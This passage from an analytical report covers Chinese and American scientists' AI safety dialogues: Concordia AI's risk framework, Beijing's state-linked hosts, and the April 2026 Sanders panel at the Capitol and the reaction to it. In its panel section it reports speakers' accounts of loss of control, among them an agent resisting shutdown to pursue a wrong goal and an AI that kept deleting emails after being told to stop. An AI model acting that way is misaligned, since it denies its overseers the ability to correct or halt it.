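Tse's claim is therefore true, but it makes the rule sound stronger than it is. He gave a fuller account on the podcast, where the host, Nathan Labenz, summarized the rule as covering "consumer-facing AI products" and thought it stronger than anything American law required. That version is fair. The op-ed also quoted Xi Jinping's warning to the Politburo in April 2025 about "unprecedented" risks, but Xi had also spoken of unprecedented opportunities in the same sentence.

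### A risk framework and a monitor

Concordia's most ambitious work with a developer is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and released in July 2025. Cognitive Revolution describes it as China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. It adapts methods from other dangerous industries, with developers identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing the model, deciding whether the result is acceptable, adding safeguards and assigning people to oversee the process.

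Like the scheme the IDAIS scientists proposed in Venice the previous September, it gives each risk a red line and an earlier warning called a yellow line. The developer can release a model below the yellow line with ordinary precautions. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and more senior approval, and the developer should stop if a model is above the red line.

The partners then applied the scheme to more than twenty models in seven risk areas, including hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception, and self-replication. They found that no model had crossed a red line, but that most had crossed the yellow line in some areas, such as persuading and manipulating people.

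The framework is voluntary, so a company that adopts it decides for itself whether to stop at a red line, and the partners can't penalize it if it doesn't. But it gives Chinese engineers a procedure in their own language, with a leading Chinese laboratory's name on it, and that may influence a Chinese company more than a statement by foreign scientists. Tse said that Concordia also works directly with leading companies on frameworks and safety practices. Concordia has not published a list of these companies or said which of them changed a product as a result.

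Concordia also runs a platform that regularly tests models and publishes the results. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. It headlined its August update "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold", which suggests that its purpose is not only to make Chinese AI look safe.

### Explaining each country to the other

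Tse and his colleagues also work in person. AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*, a biography from the Oxford initiative that co-hosted the London IDAIS meeting, describes Ng as managing Concordia's work with the United Nations, the global AI summits and Track II dialogues. Ng once worked for Wang Jisi, the scholar Kissinger offered to help with unofficial AI talks. She helped write the first international scientific report on AI safety, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both her and Scott Singer of Carnegie as contributors.

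In October 2026 a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on China's approach to AI safety. The delegation also met with technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. Maxwell (2026) summarized a Politico report on the trip in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*. Ng said the American researchers most wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the dangers.

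Maxwell did not relay Ng's answer, but the Chinese government had recently given its own. That September, when several American AI leaders called for a slowdown, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026) notes that neither government agreed at the September summit to slow anything down. Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, the nonprofit that grew out of Eric Schmidt's AI commission. That same month China's minister of state security published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

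Tse and Ng nevertheless talked with the Americans they met about the possibility of a coordinated slowdown in AI development, which is some evidence that they don't simply repeat official positions. This won't reassure everyone, because if American researchers leave such a briefing more willing to pause and Beijing has already refused, only the American side slows down. Whether the briefing helped American companies judge the situation or misled them depends on what Tse and Ng said about Beijing's refusal.

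Concordia's work explaining China to foreigners is more visible than its work for Chinese audiences, partly because it is in English. For Chinese audiences, Concordia ran a forum on AI safety at BAAI's conference in June 2023, organized what it calls China's first fellowship on AI safety and alignment, and posts in Chinese on WeChat. The programme of its Shanghai forum in July 2026 included Yoshua Bengio and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, alongside Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

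The podcast shows how persuasive such explanations can be. To help explain the Chinese public's optimism about technology, Tse described parents born in Fujian province around the 1960s, who have seen income per person in China grow more than 140-fold. Labenz, who said he had never visited China, came away describing the two countries' AI communities as similar in structure and pursuing "remarkably familiar goals". Tse also told him that technology and policy circles are much more closely connected in Chinese cities than in America. Hawks make the same observation but treat it as a reason to be wary of Chinese companies.

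### Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and the national association

Concordia is unusual among Chinese hosts in standing outside the state. The others belong to it or depend on it, to different degrees.

Xue Lan is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which organizes a yearly forum on AI cooperation and governance. Concordia hosted a session at the 2023 forum. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, explain that academics in China are often the main channel by which policy ideas reach senior leaders. Xue's work advising the State Council is therefore part of his job, and it also limits what he can say.

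Zeng Yi works at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which reports directly to China's State Council, and also heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In July 2023 he and Jack Clark of Anthropic were the outside experts who briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI, and Zeng warned about the risk of human extinction. Critics in Washington attacked Xue and Zeng over an April 2026 panel at the US Capitol.

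Tsinghua and Zeng's employer are both founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues found that its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Unlike the American and British AI safety institutes, it did not appear to test models itself, and existed mainly to represent China abroad and advise the government. The association's leaders said that the government supported it. Singer and colleagues found this credible but could not establish exactly how the association and the government were connected.

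They think the members are genuinely concerned about catastrophe, and that the government probably supports the association mostly because it wants a place in international discussions. Foreign guests hear from the association's scientists, but officials decide what happens to Chinese companies.

### The Shanghai hosts

Concordia's *AI Safety in China #19* lists Andrew Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute among the "state-backed labs" that helped found the association, along with BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. So all three Chinese partners in the IDAIS meetings in Beijing and Shanghai receive state backing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most involved in government work. Its director, Zhou, also leads a new national working group on AI safety standards that includes police and security bodies, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

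The World AI Conference in Shanghai is a government event. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Jamestown Foundation, 2026) shows how the state has used it to launch policies. In 2024 the conference issued a Shanghai Declaration in line with Chinese government documents of the time. In 2025 it produced a 13-point plan for governing AI worldwide, and in 2026 officials unveiled the World AI Cooperation Organization there. Xi Jinping gave the keynote for the first time that year. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) records his group photograph with foreign heads of state and government.

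Concordia has held a forum at the conference each year since 2024. It launched the new version of its risk monitor there on 19 July 2026, two days after Xi's speech. The conference gives Concordia an audience of officials and executives that it could not assemble alone, and the organizers, in turn, get Bengio and other independent scientists on the programme. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a discussion among specialists at Stanford, introduces the event as a venue for Beijing to pitch its own model of AI development.

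### The guardrails project

On 23 January 2026, scholars in Beijing launched the project "Building Global Consensus on AI Guardrails". They plan to collect existing AI rules, identify where they agree and differ, and propose ways to build a consensus and carry it out. Zhang (2026) reported the launch in *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing*, an article for the state newspaper China Daily. Zhang quoted two leaders of Peking University's Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding. Wang Dong, its executive director, said that countries still differ widely on how they assess the risks and where they set limits. Jia Qingguo, the director, warned by video of "a disaster unparalleled in history".

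The institute is part of a state university, and Jia has also served on the standing committee of China's top political advisory body. Zhang wrote that leading scholars from the United States backed the call, but did not name them or a funder. Like the Brookings and Tsinghua glossary, the guardrails project starts by comparing existing texts, but its scholars aim for consensus, which the glossary teams chose not to seek.

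### Money and foreign contact

Chinese law affects who can host these meetings and how hosts can fund them. Under the Overseas NGO Law, a foreign nonprofit that wants to work in China must either register an office there or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. EconoTimes explains that money for a temporary activity must go through the partner's bank account and that the partner must account for it separately. A foreign nonprofit that neither registers nor files can't run activities in China or pay others to run them.

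This may explain why SAIF's two meetings in China had Chinese institutions as partners. If SAIF used the temporary route, its donors' money for the Beijing meeting went through BAAI's account, a year before the US added BAAI to its Entity List.

The law also limits what Concordia can receive. A foreign company may buy its advice, but a foreign foundation that wanted to fund its work in China would have to follow the same rules. Replacing foreign grants with domestic donations would be difficult. Companies gave an estimated 76.6 percent of the money and goods that Chinese charitable organizations received in 2023, according to Tsinghua and the research firm Yishan Data, and a safety group would be asking for help from the sector it hopes to criticize. Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent AI safety researchers in China have "basically no money".

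Most safety research therefore happens inside established institutions. EconoTimes reports that 20 of the 28 leading groups in Concordia's 2026 edition were at universities, and that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had helped write about one paper in ten. Under the Charity Law, as amended in 2023, charitable work is to uphold the Party's leadership. Western conveners who want independent Chinese participants have few to choose from.

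Staff of Chinese state universities ordinarily need their institution's approval for official trips abroad. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the offence to cover documents and data that bear on national security, without clearly defining the limits. A Chinese engineer who wants to describe an unpublished safety test to foreigners therefore has to guess whether the law covers it. Guest and Williams advised organizers to keep such material off the agenda to protect American secrets, and doing so also protects the Chinese participants.

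### The companies that would not meet

Chinese companies are also selective about which Americans they meet. In July 2026 a bipartisan delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai on the commission's first such trip in seven years. The delegates met government officials, diplomats, think tank experts and business representatives, but China's largest technology companies refused to meet them, as Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*. Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice-chairman, said the failure to get the meetings "is itself a data point."

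Analysts told Razdan that the refusal reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. It is unclear whether officials told the companies to refuse, but the companies had their own reasons to do so. Washington was accusing Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, of improperly using Anthropic's models. The commission had also urged Congress in 2024 to fund a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. An executive who met the delegates might have supplied evidence for further American restrictions.

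The same month, Western scientists spoke in Shanghai at Concordia's forum, where the head of a state-backed laboratory was also on the programme. Americans whom Chinese hosts consider sympathetic can therefore learn about Chinese AI first-hand, while the people who write to Congress about it have to rely more on published papers, intelligence and intermediaries such as Concordia. Hawks have reason to resent this, and it also makes it harder for Chinese companies to correct what Congress believes about them.

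## The April 2026 panel at the US Capitol

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, held a public discussion at the US Capitol about the danger of AI escaping human control. Two of his four speakers were Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who had taken part in unofficial dialogues without attracting much notice in Washington. This time the Treasury secretary, members of Congress and conservative writers attacked the event, several of them before it began.

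### Who organized it

Sanders convened and chaired the panel. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), it was livestreamed for about 75 minutes, and the two Chinese speakers joined online. It was 7 a.m. on 30 April in China, so Chinese accounts give the later date. Some American coverage wrongly suggested that the Chinese speakers were there in person. Before the event, Fox News listed Zeng among those "in attendance", and Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* later put both men on stage with Sanders.

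The Western speakers were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who had recently founded a nonprofit called Evitable. Zeng mentioned that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed the Future of Life Institute's call to ban superintelligence, and he and Tegmark had both taken part in IDAIS.

No panelist opposed working with Beijing or thought the danger was exaggerated, although the 2023 guide for organizers had recommended inviting hawks. The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. The event doesn't fit any of the three tracks well, because the serving senator who ran it spoke only for himself, and the speakers addressed the public rather than working through issues with each other.

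### What the speakers said

The most complete record is the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Sanders began by asking whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Tegmark thought the risk was much higher than 20 percent if development continued without regulation. Krueger put it above 50 percent if nobody acted. Zeng agreed that the current course was "really dangerous" but gave no number.

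Broadband Breakfast reported that all four endorsed such warnings, but Sanders never asked Xue, the panelist with the most senior government role, about the odds of extinction, and Xue did not comment on them. Sanders instead asked Xue whether the world had responded effectively. Xue said it had not, because the risks are uncertain, the technology changes faster than the rules, and geopolitical rivalry makes it hard for the leading countries to cooperate.

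Krueger explained how people might lose control of AI. Companies are building agents that act on their own for long periods, and researchers can't reliably give them the intended goals. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, since it couldn't pursue the goal afterwards. As a small example, he described a researcher at Meta who asked an AI to tidy an inbox and then couldn't get it to stop deleting emails.

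Zeng said that control depends on whether people hand decisions to AI and whether they can still see when to step in. He also argued that nobody can build a provably safe AI, citing the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. That goes too far, because Gödel and Turing showed only that no single method can settle every mathematical question or predict what every program will do. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, and the IDAIS signatories in Beijing had treated such proofs as one option.

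Zeng was more hopeful than Krueger about superintelligence. He called AI "a mirror" because his institute had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a human precedent for every one. He suggested that if people learned to treat weaker species better, an AI might learn to treat people well. He also told the panel that consensus was no longer enough and the world needed measures it could carry out, which is a fair criticism of many of the dialogues he had attended.

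Asked what China was doing, Xue said its government writes rules quickly, corrects them later, works with companies and avoids heavy penalties unless the public is in clear danger. He conceded the system had weaknesses. When Sanders asked about protecting children online, Xue mentioned new rules to make sure information is accurate and true. Sanders thanked him and moved on without asking who decides what is true. Nobody asked about censorship or the Chinese state's use of AI for surveillance.

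### What they proposed

The panel produced no joint text. Xue wanted the two countries to set aside "safe zones" in which their scientists could develop safety standards, technology and protocols together, and to help poorer countries get access to AI. He also asked Americans to drop the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the two countries. Tegmark wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before selling a product, as restaurants and drug makers must. Krueger wanted Washington to ask China and other countries to stop the race, and was sure it had never tried asking. Sanders pointed to the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

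Xue's own institute at Tsinghua, the Institute for AI International Governance, described a "joint warning" in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). The article credits Xue with proposing mutual recognition of standards and shared risk-monitoring systems, neither of which he mentions in the event transcript. A week later the institute posted what it called a transcript of Xue's exchanges with Sanders, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). It includes a question about geopolitical rivalry as "the big elephant in the room" that Sanders didn't ask in those words at the event. The institute probably published answers that Xue had prepared in advance. These changes are small, but they all make the evening look more like an agreement between the two countries' scholars than it was.

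### What the critics said

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected in a post before the event, accusing Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI." He compared this to taking economic advice from Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's late socialist president. He wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard."

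Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, had made a similar point two days before the panel. Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus, and Harrigan complained that Sanders wanted to give the Chinese "a seat at the table to help decide how America handles the same technology." Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the conservative Hudson Institute, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns but thought they were "overstated." He said Americans should ask questions about child safety and lost jobs, but should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in doing so.

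Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, called Sanders's approach "crazy" because of China's record of espionage and intellectual property theft, according to Fox's *McCormick calls Sanders AI cooperation with China crazy*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen found the Chinese participation "concerning", according to Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*. On the day of the panel, Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a communist and "a threat to national security". In the long passage quoted by the liberal blog Crooks and Liars (2026), Crawford talks about Sanders's past and doesn't mention the panel.

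Jack Butler made the most developed argument in a Wall Street Journal newsletter, which Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026) reproduced. Butler argued that Americans should not collaborate with China on AI. He wrote that the Soviet Union often broke its arms agreements and that only credible American force made it comply. He also thought China's treatment of minorities and its ambition to displace the United States made it an unfit partner.

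Joe Grogan, who advised Trump on domestic policy in his first term, objected to the guests' presence itself, which he wrote "served to legitimize China's AI playbook". His Townhall column, *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026), is an early and blunt statement of this objection.

### The data center bill

Most of Grogan's column is about a bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March. It would halt the construction of new AI data centers until the country had strong safeguards, for example against mass job losses and rising electricity prices. Opponents of the bill attacked it and the panel together.

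The Fox News article about the panel makes the panel's critics look more numerous than they were. It quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, calling the moratorium "idiocy", but he said this in late March, a month before the panel. According to an article from The Hill excerpted by Progressive Review (2026), his reason was that a moratorium would let China move faster. That objection could apply to any American slowdown, whether or not Sanders spoke to Chinese scientists. The Fox article also quotes an industry group, the Data Center Coalition, and a think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, but both were criticizing the bill rather than the panel.

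Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centers through Sanders, and cited the panel as evidence. Neither Xue nor Zeng mentioned data centers, and Sanders had already called for a moratorium on them in late 2025. Grogan cited $39 million that foreign donors had given to groups opposing data centers, but he didn't say that any of it came from China or reached Sanders.

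Chinese state media run stories about the harm American data centers cause. Domino Theory reports that a former adviser to Bessent published an investigation of such coverage in May, and that Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, thought Beijing was probably exploiting complaints Americans already had.

### The two scientists' posts

Grogan called Xue and Zeng "top Chinese AI officials", and Fox News called them officials linked to China's science ministry. Xue chairs the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, and Zeng is a member. Fox describes the committee as backed by the Ministry of Science and Technology. Sanders disclosed both men's posts when he introduced them. He also introduced Xue as a senior fellow at Brookings, which the critics left out.

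Xue said at the panel that the committee had drafted principles for governing AI that gave "some general guidance" before the state wrote its laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. Government agencies issued the binding rules for chatbots. The committee therefore advises the government, and its members are academics, not ministry officials.

The critics were still right that the two men are close to the state. Both work for state institutions, and according to Fox, Zeng had told *Time* that he was "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees". That is hard to reconcile with his statement at the panel that scientists must keep "a very independent role". He also said that all four speakers came from science and science policy, which is accurate, but working in those fields in China doesn't make someone independent of the government.

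Stoll wrote that Tsinghua works closely with the Chinese military and has been linked to cyber-espionage, and described hackers who targeted networks in Alaska in 2018. Those claims matter for Americans who share research with Tsinghua, but they have little bearing on Xue, a policy scholar, or Zeng, who works elsewhere. Neither man received American technology by speaking on a livestream.

### How Sanders and the others replied

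Sanders answered Bessent and Andreessen before the panel began. He told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, "leading scientists in America can sit down with leading scientists in China" (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). He said competition did not rule out cooperation on safety. The next day he wrote that he couldn't understand how anyone could ignore the scientists' warnings (Axios, *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, 2026). A critic who wants talks left to officials could accept the comparison with Trump and still reject the conclusion, because Trump goes to Beijing as the head of a government.

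During the panel, Tegmark answered an objection about trust that Butler would raise later. He said that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not trust each other either, but each knew that a nuclear attack would be suicidal. He argued that Washington and Beijing would hold back from superintelligence once they understood that the winner of the race would be the first to lose control.

The argument depends on both governments coming to believe this. Tegmark expected that to happen as the danger became better known in national security circles, but Bessent and Butler think the greater danger is that China gets ahead. As long as officials on either side worry more about falling behind, they will see a promise to hold back as a chance for the other side to cheat.

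Tegmark also described a "Bernie-to-Bannon coalition" against uncontrolled AI, because Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon had been giving similar warnings. But Bannon's worry about AI doesn't imply that he wants Chinese scientists to help with it, and Responsible Statecraft called Sanders the only prominent politician urging serious international cooperation on the danger. A supporter writing in Common Dreams praised Sanders for putting the issue "where it belongs: inside progressive politics," but conveners who need Republican votes for a treaty are unlikely to want it tied to progressives.

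### Why this event drew fire

Publicity explains only part of the reaction. Sanders announced his speakers in advance, whereas private meetings give critics no names or statements to attack. But IDAIS and CPIFA had also published the names of Chinese participants, including Xue's.

The setting probably mattered more. Congress writes American law, so Bessent could describe an invitation to speak there as letting foreigners tell Americans how to regulate. He couldn't have said that about retired officers meeting in a Thai hotel. Sanders was also an easier target than a think tank, because he is a socialist with a long record of sympathetic remarks about communist countries and Republicans gain from attacking him on any subject. Eric Schmidt, by contrast, had argued for beating China before he described his own talks with the Chinese.

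The panel also came with a political demand. Sanders wanted to slow American AI down and had a moratorium bill that would do so. The Thailand group, by contrast, had discussed how to test weapons, which does not weaken the United States in its competition with China. People who thought the moratorium would help Beijing could cite the panel's two guests from China as proof. These factors were all present at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed, but a similar panel under a Republican defence hawk with no such bill would probably have had a gentler reception.

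### After the panel

On 11 May Bernie Sanders welcomed the plan for Trump and Xi to discuss AI at their summit that week. In his Senate office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he asked the two leaders to let top scientists share technical information and develop red lines, to ensure AI models are safe, and to work toward a treaty banning superintelligence. Hawks would dislike the first request most, because he set no limit on what the scientists could share.

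Two weeks after the panel, Trump agreed in Beijing to official talks on AI. On 14 May, Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). He attributed Beijing's interest to the American lead in AI, and said keeping that lead was "of utmost importance". The panel didn't bring about the talks. Sanders remarked during it that newspapers had already reported that AI safety was on the summit's agenda.

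In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a regulator had written safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from Sanders's Senate office. Sanders arranged another AI briefing for 16 September, which The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported would be private and open to senators of both parties. The announced speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, none of whom came from China.

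## The objection that scientist dialogues legitimize Beijing

When Joe Grogan wrote that the Capitol panel had legitimized China's approach to AI, he gave the legitimation objection in a single clause: joint meetings and statements lend outside credibility to the Chinese state's positions. Critics rarely say more than that, so it takes some reconstruction to see what they would have to show. Four things have to be true:

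1. Chinese participants say only what the state permits.
2. When Western scientists put their names beside theirs, some of the Westerners' credibility passes to the Chinese side.
3. The positions they endorse together are the state's own, or serve it.
4. Beijing gains more from the exchange than the other side learns.

The objection depends on all four. If Chinese scientists speak under tight supervision but sign a text that Beijing dislikes, their signatures do Beijing little good. If the text suits Beijing but no foreigner thinks better of Beijing because of it, the harm is small.

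### The critics and their target

No prominent China hawk appears to have made this case against SAIF or Concordia AI by name. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* (2026) cited many critics of the panel, and none of them mentioned either organization. Concordia's visit to OpenAI in October 2026 would have been easy to criticize, because it took a Beijing group into the offices of a leading American AI company. Maxwell, drawing on Politico, adds that Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted. The article quotes no critic, although it came out while the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Someone in Congress may have complained in a letter or a hearing, but any such complaint attracted little notice.

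Hawks' public remarks therefore concern an unusual event. Unlike an IDAIS meeting, the Capitol panel was public and ended without a joint statement. The critics' remarks about who the Chinese guests were apply to both, since Xue Lan has attended both, but their remarks about Sanders and data centers apply only to the panel.

### Whether Chinese participants speak for themselves

The panel's critics assumed that Xue and Zeng were not independent of the Chinese Communist Party. Representative Pat Harrigan said that Tsinghua University has "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party". *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers*, in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, called the two men "two CCP-backed academics". Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute described the evening as a partnership with the Party.

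Alex Colville, who is not a hawk and supports dialogue about catastrophic risks, makes a more careful version of the objection. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Colville argued that the Party's political goals for AI "create serious constraints on individual Chinese enterprises and scientists". The evidence includes standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025, which tell developers how to keep a chatbot's answers politically acceptable. Two scientists who contributed to those standards had also written a paper on international AI safety with Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. So the same person can be a sincere partner abroad and help write censorship rules at home. The two scientists may see no contradiction in that, or may have had little choice about the work at home.

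Conveners don't deny the constraint. Guest and colleagues expected it and advised organizers to make sure participants understand the limits of one another's influence, so that nobody loses trust when a colleague's institution later acts against the views the colleague expressed. Organizers who follow this advice won't treat a Chinese professor's signature as a promise by the Chinese state.

A better reply is that, by the Carnegie Endowment's account, the people behind China's national AI safety association influenced the government a little rather than reciting its views. Carnegie describes them as "policy entrepreneurs" who had long warned about catastrophe, and calls the association's creation a significant victory for them. Hawks can point out that Carnegie also thinks the government mainly wanted a part in global discussions.

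Chinese participants' public actions fit Carnegie's account fairly well. Thirteen people working in China signed the Beijing proposal for international audits, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua criticized Beijing for not setting out an agenda, and Xue and Zeng backed a ban on superintelligence while the foreign ministry dismissed even a slowdown as fearmongering. The state may have permitted all of this, but if permission extends to contradicting the foreign ministry, it is very weak evidence of whose opinion a professor gave.

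A government that doesn't dictate what its scientists say can still influence what they leave out. The London statement of April 2026 has an example in its only footnote, which defines the "non-state actors" whose attacks the statement covers. In the English text that Tsinghua AIR published, they include individuals, criminal groups and "other non-governmental entities". In the official Chinese translation, they are actors whom no government has authorized. The English therefore covers a private company that hacks under contract to a ministry, but the Chinese doesn't, because the ministry authorized the work.

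One such company is i-Soon, a private Chinese firm whose employees the US Justice Department charged in March 2025 with hacking for China's security ministries. The difference may be a translator's accident, and nothing suggests that the Western signatories noticed it, but it occurs at the one point where an exact translation would have been awkward for Beijing.

### Lending credibility

Grogan wrote about the panel again two weeks later in a column for Townhall (2026): "The platforming of representatives from our greatest adversary was quite enough." If that is right, the harm comes from sharing a stage, regardless of what anyone says there.

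People who run Track II dialogues have heard similar doubts from their own colleagues. Ryan Hass of Brookings said in July 2026 that he had met scepticism about such talks both in government and since leaving it. He asked R. David Edelman for an answer, and Edelman said participants explore ideas rather than policies, and governments keep "total deniability" about the results. He added that officials don't have time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies, so they depend on outsiders who do.

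That answers the worry that professors might commit the United States to something, but not Grogan's worry, which is about what Beijing can claim. Beijing can cite a text when that is convenient, even if it is also free to disown it.

The objection depends on who needs more credibility. Like Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao has a Turing Award, and he doesn't need Bengio beside him for computer scientists to listen. The Chinese government is short of credibility abroad, but its main statements on governing AI don't cite the IDAIS texts. The clearest beneficiary is Tsinghua. Tsinghua AIR's notice of the London meeting opens with its founder, Zhang Ya-Qin, and then lists Bengio, Yao and Stuart Russell as the scientists who joined him. The notice is publicity for a state university, but universities everywhere publish similar ones.

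The Chinese state gets more from attendance at its own events. Xinhua's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) begins with the guests at the Shanghai conference, among them scholars and researchers from more than 100 countries and international organizations, and records what "the Conference" noted, recognized and stressed. It is dated 17 July 2026, the first day of the four-day conference, so any independent scientist who spoke on the later days was already counted among the guests when the organizers announced their conclusions. Concordia's head, Brian Tse, was closer to the organizers. GovAI lists him as an adviser to the conference on AI governance, though there is no evidence that he contributed to the statement.

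So Grogan has described a real effect, but conferences produce it more than consensus statements do, because the signatories decide what goes into the statements. SAIF's 2025 Shanghai meeting is the borderline case, because it was held on the eve of that year's conference. Moving such a meeting by a month would be somewhat less convenient for the conveners and would deprive the Chinese government of a photograph. The photograph's value is unclear, since neither the critics nor the conveners have offered any evidence that foreigners think better of Chinese AI policy after seeing famous scientists in Shanghai.

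### Three texts side by side

Fox News wrote that Xue and Zeng had championed ways of governing AI that would expand China's role in writing global rules, which also worried Bessent. Readers can check whether scientists who sign statements with Chinese colleagues endorse Beijing's positions, because both sides publish their positions.

The documents include the London statement and the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released in October 2023, the same week as the scientists' first meeting near Oxford. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives the full text of the chair's statement from Shanghai, the most recent official position.

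| Subject | London scientists, 2026 | Ministry's Initiative, 2023 | Conference chair, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists and criminals using AI | Main subject | Countries should fight it together | The same, with global crisis mechanisms |
| Human control | Warning about losing it | AI must always remain under it | The same |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Harden hospitals, water, power grids | Not mentioned | Threat to finance, electricity, telecoms, transport |
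| Stricter rules for riskier systems | Yes, with early access for the authorities | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms |
| Sanctions and trade barriers | Not mentioned | Opposed | Supply chains should stay stable |
| Equal rights to develop AI | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Respect for other social systems | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Countries with special duties | Leading AI countries, above all the US and China | "Major countries", on military AI | None named |
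| Open models | Delay dangerous releases | Share on open-source terms | Encourage "in a responsible manner" |
| Legally required tests before release | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Screening DNA orders, guarding pathogen data | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The documents agree, or nearly agree, on the first four subjects, but that doesn't show that the scientists took their views from Beijing. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* argues that Beijing borrowed from British and American proposals. The ministry's drafters used those proposals' vocabulary on testing and risk management, and added clauses to protect China's sovereignty and its access to AI.

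Those added clauses are the ones most useful to the Chinese government, and none of them appear in the London text. In the Initiative, the ministry opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Chinese diplomats use "unilateral coercive measures" to mean sanctions, and in October 2023 readers would have understood it as a reference to American export controls on chips. The chair's statement has a milder call for stable supply chains and fair competition, perhaps because the hosts wanted it to be acceptable to guests from over a hundred countries. The London text has no sentence on chips, and it would be odd for scientists carrying Beijing's message to leave out the demand that Beijing makes most often.

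Interest in equal access to AI extends beyond China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations before the United Nations' July 2026 dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Beijing's emphasis on access therefore addresses a concern that other governments share, and 29 countries signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Scientists writing without governments present were likely to set different priorities.

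The London signatories also gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. This is in tension with the official Chinese formula of "equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries", under which no two powers should decide matters for everyone else.

### The same words, used differently

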